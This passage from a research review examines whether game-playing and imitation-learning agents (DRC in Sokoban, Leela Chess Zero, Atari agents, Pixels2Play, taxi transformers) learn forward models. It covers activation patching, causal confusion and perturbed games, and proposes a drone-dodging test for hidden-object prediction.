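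The weights in the second stage encode the rule that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right. Together with the negative values at walls, they form part of a forward model, although the network had no training target for one. The rule also works on boards much larger than those in training, which measured 10 × 10 squares including their outer walls. After the researchers multiplied the extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level. They found the same kinds of weights in four other networks they trained independently.

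Whether this amounts to planning depends on how the network chooses between routes. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it scores several complete plans and picks the best, though they had low confidence in that conclusion. The later study found that routes do compete, but a route's strength doesn't reflect its length. A short route usually wins because it connects a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this finding to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

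The network therefore represents alternatives and chooses between them, as planning requires, but it compares them using a shortcut that suits Sokoban. That shortcut would probably work badly in a game where the quickest route is often the most dangerous.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone. Without the search, it chooses a move in a single pass and still plays very strongly. From 900,000 puzzles, they selected about 22,500 that this network solves but a weaker version does not. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate. The knight's move makes sense only because of the rook's move, the third in the sequence.

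The researchers used activation patching to locate the information behind each solution. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered copy, with a piece added or moved so that the solution no longer worked. They copied one square's activations from the altered run into the original run and measured how much less the network favoured the right move.

The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Patching it in the tenth layer would typically reduce a 50% probability for the right first move to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's own square and the squares that had been altered, would on average reduce it only to about 37%.

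Jenner and colleagues also found a route by which this information reaches the decision. In a transformer, attention weights control how much information passes between positions, which here are squares of the board. One attention head in the twelfth layer has 4,096 such weights, one for each pair of squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, zeroing the single weight that links the third move's square to the first move's square had an effect large enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Zeroing the other 4,095 together had much less effect. A probe also correctly identified the third move's square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

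These experiments followed only one line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) also used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, between which the network was almost evenly split. Patching the square of the later move in one line often made the network favour the other line, as expected if it weighs the two against each other. Cruz also found effects of the fifth and seventh moves, which grew weaker with distance. Cruz concludes that the results can't settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

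A network can also find the right move by looking ahead and then play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which it would have chosen the right move at an intermediate layer but chose a different one in its final output. These puzzles still showed signs of look-ahead. A probe could decode the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved, and cutting the link between the two squares still made the right move less likely.

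The last layers tended to favour safer moves, while most of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations against this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network gained 519 solutions and lost 129 with the same change. Failing a behavioural test is therefore weak evidence that an agent has no forecast, since a habit may have overridden the forecast.

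Leela's training makes it a weaker example than DRC of learning to predict without being trained to. Jenner and colleagues explain that the network learned from the results of tree searches by an earlier model. Its target for each move was the share of the search's visits that the move received. If 700 of 800 visits went to a sacrifice because the search had found the checkmate that follows, the target for the sacrifice would be 0.875. Like the targets for MuZero's policy, this target already reflects what happens several moves later, so the network could match it by looking ahead or by recognising familiar kinds of position. Training never required the network to represent or output the later moves, but it did reward matching the results of a search that had looked ahead.

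DRC's rewards contained no such results. Its agent had to discover through its own play which pushes led to a finished level.

### Does the test assume its own answer?

Richens and colleagues object that this kind of test can assume the causal model it is supposed to establish. To judge whether an action fits an altered forecast, a researcher needs an account of what the altered activations represent and what an agent with that forecast would do. Suppose raising one activation in the road game makes the figure wait. A researcher who believes the activation means "a car will be on the crossing in one second" would conclude that the agent uses a forecast. But the figure would also wait if the activation meant "the distance is less than twice the speed", or simply "wait".

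A high success rate is poor evidence of foresight when the altered activations are close to the output. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) changed the channels that hold DRC's next move, and the agent's action changed as intended 99.7% of the time, the highest rate of any group of channels they tested. This shows only that the network carries out the move it has selected.

The experiments with long routes are less vulnerable, because an activation that meant only "go right now" could not have produced their results. Bush and colleagues altered the activations at squares that the figure would reach only later, and the network filled in the rest of the route. The weights that extend routes are further evidence, because they show how the network gets from one box position to the next. Researchers still had to interpret these weights, but the interpretation led them to a change that let the network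 solve a much larger level.

Researchers can also change the game instead of the network. Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route after the level had begun, and in their examples the decoded plan changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in some levels but not in others. They suggest that the network may stop searching once it has a complete route. The procedure behind Theorem 1 does not involve interpreting activations, but it needs an agent that accepts goals.

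### Games that wait for the player

In Sokoban, boxes move only when the agent pushes them, so DRC's forecasts of where boxes will go are also its plans. If a researcher writes "right" into the plan for a square, the box goes right and the forecast comes true. Changing a forecast of a car's position, by contrast, would not move the car. DRC is therefore good evidence that a model-free agent can learn what its actions do, but it doesn't show that such an agent learns to predict the path of something that moves by itself.

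Chess comes slightly closer because the network doesn't control the opponent, but the evidence is weakest for the opponent's moves. Jenner and colleagues found that the square of the opponent's reply was much less important than that of the player's next move. Cruz found no significant direct effect of the opponent's moves when they landed on squares that no other move used, although probes could decode some information about them. Jenner and colleagues mention that this may be because the reply was usually obvious in these puzzles. Players also take turns in chess, so the network never has to predict when a piece will arrive.

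Mini PacMan, a simplified version of *Pac-Man*, does have moving obstacles. In the version that Guez and colleagues used, each ghost has a 95% chance of moving at each step, whatever the player does. In slides about their study, Bush and colleagues report evidence that a DRC agent plans forwards in this game, over a distance that varies with the situation. They also report preliminary evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent whose network has no memory, so planning may not depend on DRC's design.

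An agent could plan a route past ghosts using only where they are now, without predicting where they will go. To test for prediction, a researcher could decode the agent's forecast of where a ghost will be in several steps and alter only that forecast, leaving the ghost's present position and direction intact. If the forecast is changed to put the ghost in a corridor that is still empty on the screen, an agent that uses the forecast should avoid that corridor.

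## Changing distractors, causes and rules

Researchers can also change the game without changing the network. An agent that forecasts a car's path from its position and speed should still play well if researchers repaint the car, because colour doesn't affect the path. If they change how cars move, the agent should make the mistakes that the old rule would lead to. These tests can expose causal confusion, in which an agent acts on something that merely accompanied the right action in training.

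### Braking because the brake light is on

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two networks learn to drive by behaviour cloning. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both match the recorded driver closely, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

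Suppose the driver brakes for 10 frames at each pedestrian, and the light turns on and off one frame after the brake. The rule "brake if the light is on" then matches the driver's actions in all but two frames per pedestrian: the first frame of braking, when the light is still off, and the first frame afterwards, when it is still on. In the recordings, the driver's braking turns the light on. When a network that follows this rule drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it never starts to brake. If it brakes once by chance, it keeps braking because its own braking keeps the light on.

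An agent that receives its own past actions can make the same mistake without any light. At 20 actions a second, a player who changes buttons about once a second repeats the previous action in 19 frames out of 20. An agent that always copied its previous action would match the player in those frames but miss the frame in which the player steps off the kerb, where a forecast of the traffic would help most. Because copying already matches most of the recorded actions, a forecast could improve the match only slightly.

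De Haan and colleagues tested this in Atari games by printing a symbol for the previous action on the screen. In *Pong*, the network with the symbol predicted held-out recordings better than the network without it, but scored lower when it played. Across their tasks, networks that received the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to play as well as networks that didn't, or never played as well.

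They also cite an earlier study of driving in *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the recorded driver's behavior better than one that didn't, but it drove only about half as far (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). This complicates research on prediction, because an agent needs a history to keep track of a hidden car, but that history also lets it repeat its own past behavior.

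Researchers disagree about the diagnosis. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) argues that many accounts confuse causality with covariate shift, where the agent's own actions lead it to inputs that differ from those in the recordings. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) instead describes the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light. Either way, a researcher can detect the problem by switching the light on without a hazard and by adding a hazard while the light is off.

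### The toy braking task

Yue and colleagues studied causal confusion in Pixels2Play, an agent whose inputs include its own past actions. It comes in four sizes, from 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The agent learned from more than 8,300 hours of recordings of experienced players in over 40 games, including shooters, racing games and *Minecraft*. Less than 1% of the data is corrections, in which a person took over after an earlier version of the agent got stuck. The corrections show how to recover from the agent's own mistakes, which experienced players rarely make.

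Yue and colleagues explain that without past actions as input, the agent tended to act continuously, unlike a human player. Including past actions led to pronounced causal confusion when training data was scarce or when the main network had to produce every key press and mouse movement itself. Adding data and a small separate network to work out the individual presses greatly reduced this confusion.

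To study the problem in isolation, they built a toy version of the braking task. The network receives five numbers. One indicates whether an obstacle is present, another whether the brake was on at the previous step, and the other three are random noise. The network learns from a driver who brakes exactly when there is an obstacle. Obstacles last for several steps, so the light usually agrees with the right action. The score is

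c = log p(brake | obstacle, no light) − log p(brake | light, no obstacle)

A network that brakes with a probability of 0.9 for the obstacle and 0.01 for the light scores log 90, or about 4.5. If the probabilities are 0.1 for the obstacle and 0.9 for the light, the score is about −2.2. The score is 0 if the network is equally likely to brake for either, and infinite if it always brakes for the obstacle and never for the light.

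Networks with more layers learned to rely on the obstacle sooner. A linear network made no progress, although it could solve the task by giving all its weight to the obstacle. This is surprising because, with the usual loss for this kind of choice, a linear network has no poor solutions to get stuck in. The result may therefore depend on the learning rate or the length of training.

Both features in the toy task describe the present or the immediate past. A purely reactive network that brakes whenever an obstacle is in view gets a perfect score. The score can therefore show whether a network responds to the right cause, but not whether it predicts anything.

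### Swapping frames in real games

Commercial games don't come with a list of causes and distractors, so Yue and colleagues measured something broader, namely how much the agent's choice depends on the images. They divided each recording into 10 parts and replaced each frame, with a probability of one half, with a frame from another scene in the same game. The past actions stayed as they were. At the end of each part, they compared the network's action probabilities p for the original frames with its probabilities q for the altered ones, using the KL divergence:

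KL = Σₐ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a))

The divergence is 0 if swapping the frames makes no difference, as with a network that only copies its previous action, and higher if the network relies on the images.

Yue and colleagues trained each size of network on 6%, 12%, 25%, 50% and 100% of a fixed set of about 500 million frames. For each combination, they scored the version with the lowest error on test recordings. Scores generally rose with network size and the amount of data, but this pattern broke down on the smallest data set, about 30 million frames. The team suggests that simply using larger networks and more varied data may be a practical way to reduce causal confusion.

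The score measures how much an agent relies on images, not whether it predicts. An agent that jumps aside whenever a rocket fills the screen relies entirely on images but need not predict anything. The images can also contain distractors. The driving network that brakes at the dashboard light would get a high score, because swapping the frames would replace the light along with the road.

A network can also score higher just because it is more confident. For example, if there are two possible actions and a network gives "forward" a probability of 0.8 with the original frames and 0.2 with the altered ones, the divergence is 0.83. Multiplying the network's raw outputs by 3.3 before converting them to probabilities changes the two probabilities to about 0.99 and 0.01 and raises the divergence to about 4.5. The most probable action in every situation stays the same, and so does the relative influence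 of the images and past actions, but the score is more than five times as high.

Confidence could explain some of the differences in score between networks, but not the whole score, because a network that ignores the images scores 0 however confident it is. Yue and colleagues found that scores kept rising after networks began to overfit, which often makes networks overconfident. At some points in training, a 600-million-parameter network trained on 30 million frames scored higher than the same network trained on 500 million. Choosing the version with the lowest test error reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because networks that predict the player better also tend to be more confident.

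A researcher could rescale each network's outputs to the same average confidence before comparing scores, or count how often the preferred action changes. To learn more about memory, they could swap only frames more than half a second old. An agent that tracks a car behind a billboard has to depend on those older frames, whereas one that reacts to the current view would hardly change its actions after the swap.

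### Following the wrong paddle in *Pong*

In the Atari version of *Pong*, the agent plays against a built-in opponent whose paddle constantly follows the ball, so that paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents can learn to position their own paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Neither ordinary play nor maps of which parts of the screen influence the agent reveal this. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, note that these maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so an observer could think that the agent follows the ball.

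To find out, researchers can break the link between the opponent and the ball. The code of the old Atari games isn't public, so *HackAtari* (2024) alters the games by overwriting values in the console's memory while they run. In its "lazy enemy" version of *Pong*, the opponent stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball moves as before, so an agent that forecasts the ball's path from the ball's own motion should play just as well.

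Blüml and colleagues tested agents on this and many other altered games without further training. The table gives typical scores before and after a change for three model-free methods, DQN, PPO and IMPALA. A *Pong* score is the agent's points minus the opponent's and ranges from −21 to 21.

| Game | Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | Opponent stays still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
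| *Breakout* | Paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| *Breakout* | All bricks turn red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| *Space Invaders* | Shields move by 1 pixel | 4,173 → 1,314 | 1,406 → 1,533 | 11,514 → 10,415 |
| *Space Invaders* | Shields move by 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

The *Pong* results are strong evidence that the DQN and PPO agents didn't rely on predicting the ball's path from its motion. These agents went from winning easily to losing heavily, although the ball was in full view and followed the same rules. The IMPALA agent's small drop is within measurement uncertainty. It apparently didn't need the opponent's paddle, but it could have kept its own paddle level with the ball without predicting the ball's path.

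An agent's score may collapse after a colour change because the agent no longer recognises the objects. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, an agent can't forecast the path of a ball it doesn't recognise. Blüml and colleagues also tested a version of PPO that receives masks marking where objects are, whatever their colour. When the paddle and ball turned red, its score barely changed, from 259 to 256. The ordinary agent therefore seems to have failed because it didn't recognise the objects, which leaves open whether it forecast the ball's path when it could recognise the ball.

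*Freeway* resembles the road game, since the player guides a chicken across a busy highway. When the cars stopped on the road, the PPO agent's score fell from 31 to about 7, though the result varied widely between runs. When they stopped at the edge of the screen, the score rose to 39. A stopped car has a speed of zero, so a forecast and the rule about twice the speed would both allow the chicken to pass in front of it. An agent that failed when cars stopped on the road was probably using neither, or was reacting badly to a road unlike any it had seen in training.

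### How people handled the same changes

A drop in an agent's score would mean little if the changes made the games harder, so Blüml and colleagues also tested about 130 people on 15 of the games, at least eight per game. The participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it and an altered version for 15 minutes each. Their scores rose on the altered version in 13 games, mostly by a large amount. They fell slightly in *Bank Heist*, which gained extra police cars, and clearly in *Ms. Pac-Man*, which had a new maze. The IMPALA agents lost more than half their score in 10 of the 15 games, and agents trained with the other methods did worse.

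The comparison shows that most of these versions were easy for someone who understood the game, but not that people succeeded by forecasting. People had a lifetime of experience with objects that change colour or stop moving, and they could keep learning during the 15 minutes, while the agents' networks stayed fixed.

Some changes to the games also removed a source of points. In *Kangaroo*, the player climbs towards a baby kangaroo while monkeys attack. Without the monkeys and the coconuts they throw, the PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0. Blüml and colleagues observe that agents in this game learn to fight enemies rather than reach the baby. Such an agent could predict the game perfectly and still score nothing when the enemies are removed.

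Pixels2Play had a similar difficulty with a maze in *Quake*, where the player has to press three red buttons to open a door. The agent pressed all three in about 20% of trials without instructions and in about 80% when told to press the red button. Yue and colleagues explain that players often press a button while turning, so the recordings give little sign that the button is important. Training didn't give the agent the goal of opening the door, so its failure doesn't show whether it knew what the buttons did.

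### Detours in Manhattan

Changing the route tests whether an agent knows more than the sequences it has practised. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, and the network learned to predict the next turn. Since turns are actions, this amounts to behaviour cloning without images.

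The networks did very well on ordinary tests, and nearly 100% of their preferred next turns were legal. But legality can be a weak test. Vafa and colleagues show this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. Columns are rarely full, so a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, chooses a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

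Vafa and colleagues therefore forced the taxi off its route by replacing some turns with the legal turn that the network gave the lowest probability. With 10% of turns replaced, a network trained on shortest routes completed only 6% of rides without an illegal turn, while one trained on random wandering completed 100%. With 75% replaced, the figures were 0% and 51%. They also used each network's routes to reconstruct the street map those routes implied. Even the map from the network trained on random wandering contained impossible streets, and they concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the real map.

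Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the same networks in *World Modeling in Transformers* and reached a different conclusion about the one trained on random wandering. The table shows how many intersections they could reliably identify from the activations, how often a probe found the intersection a given turn would lead to, and how often the taxi reached its destination in a version of the 75% detour test.

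| Rides used in training | Intersections identified | Next intersection found | Detours completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes with variations | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random wandering | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

Interventions support the result for random wandering. Beckmann and colleagues activated the features for one intersection and then gave the network a turn as input. In 76.6% of cases, the features that grew most were those for the correct next intersection out of more than 4,500. The network has thus learned which state follows from a given state and action, which counts as a forward model of the streets. It learned this model without any target that named an intersection along the way, but it seems to use the model to track where the taxi is rather than to look ahead.

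The network failed on detours largely because it confused the current intersection with others. The features for different intersections overlap, and on long rides that were still far from the destination, the signal for the current intersection became weak enough for others to interfere. The network then chose turns that would have been legal somewhere else. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every turn, success on detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. This confirms part of the explanation, but more than a quarter of the rides still failed.

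The illegal turns thus had two different causes, which the behavioural test alone could not distinguish. The networks trained on shortest routes mostly lacked the map, while the network trained on random wandering had a good map but sometimes got its position wrong.

### Good forecasts and the wrong law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer specifically to predict each planet's next position, using 10 million simulated solar systems. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to output the gravitational force on each planet, and its answers were poor.

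Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that fitted those answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They found a different, meaningless formula for each sample of solar systems, such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)). They conclude that the network had learned rules of thumb for particular tasks instead of a single law.

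The result is weaker evidence against a forward model than it may seem. The network could forecast planets' positions extremely well, and Kepler did the same without a concept of force. The positions may also have lacked information needed to predict the force. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass when its sun is far heavier, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. The comparison model that did recover Newton's law received the masses directly. Missing information about mass can't explain errors in the direction of the force, however, because the direction depends only on where the planet and the sun are.

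Vafa and colleagues found similar limits in *Othello*. They took networks that predict moves and trained them to output the whole board. Many of the boards were wrong but had the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had apparently recovered little more of the board than they needed to predict moves. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network also groups intersections with the same legal turns, but that it has a detailed map as well, and that the grouping makes small position errors less harmful.

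Even explicit training to forecast can produce knowledge that doesn't carry over to a new task, so a high score after action-only training is weak evidence of a general forward model. But the taxi network, trained only on actions, did learn how its world changes, provided the rides took it through many unusual situations. The choice of recorded rides mattered more than the size of the network. Most recorded game play is more like the shortest routes than the random wandering, because experienced players avoid situations that a less skilled agent soon gets into. The result also doesn't extend to objects that move by themselves, because Manhattan's streets are fixed.

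### When failure counts against a forward model

An agent's failure in a changed game is evidence against a forward model only if an accurate model of the original game would still have worked there. The table shows how this applies to the road game.

| Change | Would an accurate model of the old game still work? | Other explanations for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cars have a new colour | Yes | The agent doesn't recognise the cars |
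| Brake lights stop working | Yes, if the lights never affected the cars | The road looks unfamiliar |
| Cars drive at new speeds under the old rules | Yes | The agent misjudges speed or loses track of a car |
| Crossing no longer earns points | Yes | The agent still pursues its old goal |
| Cars follow a new rule | No | The agent applies the old rule |

For the first four changes, a researcher can rule out other explanations for a failure by checking whether the agent still handles easy cases. If it avoids a single repainted car at close range but misjudges every gap in traffic, it has recognised the car, and the failure more likely comes from how it judges the gaps.

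Results from a new rule should be interpreted the opposite way, because failure can then be evidence for a forward model. Suppose that in training, cars always halve their speed when they pass a sign. A car is 12 tiles away, moving at 7 tiles a second, and the sign is 6 tiles ahead of it. Crossing takes two seconds, during which the car will cover 6 tiles at full speed and 4 at half speed, so it will still be 2 tiles from the figure. An agent that has learned the rule should cross, while one that compares the distance with twice the current speed should wait.

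The researcher then removes the slowing but leaves the sign. The car covers 14 tiles, so the agent that forecasts by the old rule steps out and gets hit, and the reactive agent survives. A memorised habit of crossing near signs could produce the same accident, so the researcher should also move the sign. Under the old rule, crossing is safe if the sign is less than 10 tiles ahead of the car. An agent that steps out when the sign is 9 tiles ahead and waits when it is 11 tiles ahead is making the mistakes an outdated forecast would produce. The people in simulated weak gravity who timed their catches for Earth's gravity revealed their knowledge of falling in much the same way.

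If the accidents continue after many cars have failed to slow down, the agent hasn't updated its model. Updating is a separate ability, and the theory of causal models suggests that adapting to changed rules can require knowledge that playing the original game well does not. Most game-playing agents keep their parameters fixed during play, so they can adjust only by remembering recent events. An agent that sees a single frame at a time cannot notice that the rule has changed. Continued failure would count against an agent with a longer memory if its training had included both roads where cars slow down and roads where they don't, because it would have had reason to learn to tell them apart by watching the first few cars.

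## A worked test for moving obstacles

A single experiment can combine several of these tests by hiding an obstacle, changing its speed, varying what the agent saw earlier and then examining the network. The design below is a proposal with illustrative numbers. It tests whether Pixels2Play, which learned only to copy players' actions, can work out where a hidden obstacle is after it bounces off a wall.

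### What existing benchmarks supply

Recent benchmarks contain parts of such a test. *LIBERO-Dynamic* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made the objects in 40 simulated robot tasks move at three speeds, and kept them moving while the robot's policy computed its next actions. Six policies that succeeded in at least 94% of trials with static objects succeeded in only 27% to 58% with moving ones. All six did worse as the objects moved faster.

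Seeing past frames and actions seemed to help. After training on demonstrations with moving objects, a policy that received one frame improved by 8.8 percentage points, and a version that received five frames and 16 past actions improved by 21.7. But several frames reveal an object's speed, so the second version may only have reacted better, without predicting. Ren and colleagues excluded objects that would leave the camera's view and used the same paths and speeds in training and testing.

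Other benchmarks vary the motion more. *DynamicVLA* (2026) includes sudden changes of direction, and *DynaWM* (2026) includes collisions and different speeds. *LIBERO-Occ* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that robot policies do much worse when something blocks the view, but it extends tasks in which objects normally stay still.

Some benchmarks test forecasting directly. In *DynaHOI* (2026), a model watches a moving target and then must predict where a simulated hand can intercept it. In *DynaPix* (2026), a model must pick the correct future frame of a scene from four candidates, and the wrong ones mostly show the same scene at other times. A model that does well on these tests might still not use forecasts when it acts.

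*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) uses a version of the video game *Freeway* in which the traffic keeps moving while the agent thinks. It scores agents by how many steps they take to cross, which doesn't show how they judged the gaps in traffic. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) includes obstacle avoidance, but its agents receive text instead of images, and the software that writes the text may calculate timing features for them. *GameWorld* (2026) notes that flapping slightly early or late in *Flappy Bird* can determine whether an agent makes any progress, so a low score there may reflect only poor timing.

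None of these benchmarks combines a hidden bounce, different histories that lead to the same picture, and an agent trained only on actions, but a small new game could.

### The game and the agent

Pixels2Play is a good candidate because its weights, code and training data are public and it receives up to 10 seconds of history. Yue and colleagues also built two simple test games for it in Godot, a free game engine, which gave them full control over the layout. A researcher could build a third the same way.

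The new game shows a room from the side. The player's figure stands on the floor, and a drone flies along a rail near the ceiling, bouncing off the right-hand wall without losing speed. From time to time the drone stops and a lamp lights. Six frames later, the drone drops a bomb straight down, which hits the figure if the figure is within 10 pixels to either side. The agent can press left, press right or do nothing, and the figure moves 2 pixels a frame.

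In the test, a screen covers the rail and the wall for the last 10 frames (half a second) of the drone's flight and stays in place until the bomb falls. The agent has to dodge without having seen where the drone stopped.

The researcher records the direction of the agent's first press after the lamp lights and how many frames it took. A press that comes after the bomb appears doesn't count, because it could be a reaction to the bomb. Until the lamp lights, the game ignores the agent's buttons, and the researcher enters "nothing pressed" as its past actions. Otherwise the agent could walk along under the drone and use its own position as a record of where the drone was.

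Pixels2Play first needs training on recordings of the game. A short script can produce these by stepping away from the drone whenever the lamp lights. The drone is in full view throughout the training rounds, so the script's key presses depend only on where the drone is now, not on where it will be later. People would be less suitable demonstrators because they anticipate where the drone will go.

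A second copy of Pixels2Play practises with the hidden drone and learns the correct presses directly, to check that this network can do the task. Pixels2Play shrinks each frame to 192 × 192 pixels and compresses it into a single token, so differences of a few pixels may be lost. If the second copy fails, the researcher should enlarge all the distances and try again.

The researcher should also run the test twice, first with the game paused while the network computes and then in real time. *AutoPILOT* (2026) does this with a set of existing games and uses the drop in performance to measure how much an agent's slowness hurts its play.

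### The hidden bounce

Suppose the drone is 12 pixels from the wall and moving towards it at 3 pixels a frame when the screen closes. It reaches the wall after 4 frames and flies back for 6, so it ends up 18 pixels from the wall. An agent that extrapolates in a straight line over those 10 frames would put it at 12 − 30 = −18, which is 18 pixels beyond the wall and 36 pixels from the true position. An agent that freezes the drone where it was last visible would be wrong by only 6 pixels.

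If the drone starts 24 pixels from the wall instead, it reaches the wall after 8 frames and flies back for 2, ending 6 pixels away. A straight-line prediction is then wrong by 12 pixels, and predicting that the drone stays at its starting position is wrong by 18. The first two rows of the table show these cases, with the figure standing 9 pixels from the wall. All positions in the table are distances from the wall in pixels.

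| Speed (pixels a frame) | Last visible position | True position | Frozen position | Straight-line position | Correct press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 18 | 12 | −18 | Right |
| 3 | 24 | 6 | 24 | −6 | Left |
| 1.5 | 12 | 3 | 12 | −3 | Left |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 24 | −16 | Right |

The agent that treats the drone as stationary predicts that it will be to the left of the figure in both of the first two cases, so the agent presses right both times and survives only the first. The agent that extrapolates in a straight line predicts that the drone will be to the right both times, so it presses left and survives only the second. An agent that applies the bounce rule presses right in the first case and left in the second, and survives both. A researcher who ran only one of the two cases could easily mistake one of the simpler agents for the one that applies the rule.

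Freezing is a realistic mistake. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) started with V-JEPA 2, a network trained to fill in missing parts of videos. They trained it further, often showing part of the picture at first and then hiding it until the end of the clip. They then tested its predictions for a moving ball that had been out of sight for 0.8 seconds. In 77% of scenes, the prediction was closest to a ball that had stopped where it was last visible, and in only 18% it was closest to one that had kept moving.

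A small error can also be misleading. An agent that ignored everything it had seen and always guessed 12 pixels would be wrong by only 6 pixels in each of the first two cases. It would press right both times, so checking the direction of the press reveals the problem.

An agent could still pass both cases by habit, pressing right if the drone disappeared close to the wall and left if it disappeared further away. The last two rows rule this out, because the same starting positions now require the opposite presses. The practice rounds use speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 5 pixels a frame, so 1.5 and 4 are new to the agent but within the range it has seen. *Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes modes of the Atari game *Freeway* with different traffic. Researchers could also use these to test new speeds, but they would have to add the screen.

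The last comparison agent is a trained policy without memory. The simplest choice is a copy of Pixels2Play trained with a history of one frame. When the lamp lights, it receives the same picture in all four cases, so it has no basis for choosing different presses. A small network like the one in *Cortex* (2026), which plays *Quake* from four frames at a time, would be quicker to train. One training pass takes about three minutes after another network has processed the images. In the drone game, all four frames would show the closed screen.

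NitroGen would also work, as long as the researcher uses only the first of the 16 actions it generates each time. Otherwise, a button press generated while the drone was still visible could take effect after the screen had closed.

### Getting used to the screen

Pixels2Play needs some training with the screen so that the image is familiar, but that training should not teach it what to do when the drone is behind the screen.

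In these practice clips, the screen closes over a parked drone and opens again while the lamp stays dark. An ordinary round follows, with the drone in full view. The agent trains on the actions in the ordinary round but not on those recorded while the screen is closed. If it trained on those too, it would learn to do nothing whenever the screen closed. Yue and colleagues used the same method for their correction data, training on the person's actions but not on the agent's own.

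To check that this has worked, the researcher closes the screen over an empty part of the rail while the drone flies in view elsewhere. The agent should dodge about as reliably as before.

### Same picture, different past

The first two rows of the table form a pair. When the lamp lights, the current frame and the previous 10 are the same in both trials, and only older frames differ. If the agent presses right in one trial and left in the other more often than expected by chance, it must be using what it saw before the screen closed.

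*Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) applies this method to robot policies. It creates two possible histories that end in the same current input, checks that the inputs match, and compares the policy's actions. A change in action doesn't by itself show that memory guides the policy correctly. For example, drones moving 3 pixels a frame that disappear 6 and 12 pixels from the wall end up 24 and 18 pixels from it, so the correct press is right both times. An agent that assumes each drone stayed where it disappeared would press left in the first case and right in the second, so its memory would change its action but make the first press wrong.

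A second kind of pair tests whether the agent uses the rule for the bounce. In some practice rounds the drone bounces off a green rubber wall, and in others it stops at a red sticky wall. In the test, the screen covers the wall as well. A drone that disappears at 12 pixels ends up at 18 if the wall is rubber, so the agent should press right, and at 0 if the wall is sticky, so it should press left. The drone's flight looks the same in both trials until the screen closes, so the agent can't choose correctly from the drone's position and speed alone.

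The agent could have learned to press left whenever the wall is red. The researcher can check for this with a drone that disappears 45 pixels from a sticky wall. After 10 frames the drone is still 15 pixels from the wall, so the agent should press right.

The researcher can also measure how strongly the agent relies on its history, whether or not it uses that history correctly. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) does this by replacing a robot's recent states with copies of the current one, which keeps the amount of input the same. In the drone game, the researcher would replace all earlier frames with copies of the closed screen.

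### Catching instead of dodging

Even an agent that passes these trials may have learned only when to press each button. To find out, the researcher changes the goal so that the drone carries a parcel and the figure has to catch it. If the drone has stopped 18 pixels from the wall and the figure is at 9, dodging requires a press to the right and catching requires a press to the left. A forward model would support either choice, because the drone's position is the same under both goals. An agent with only a learned anticipatory response would still press right.

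Pixels2Play accepts text instructions, but Yue and colleagues report that it follows only simple ones similar to those in its training data, so it would need to practise catching with the drone in view. The drone never reaches the wall in those practice rounds, so the agent does not practise catching after a bounce.

An agent could pass this test by choosing its usual dodge and then pressing the opposite button. A habit of pressing left or right doesn't determine how far to go, so the researcher can rule this out by recording where the figure stops. The figure starts 40 pixels from the wall and has 20 frames to get under the drone.

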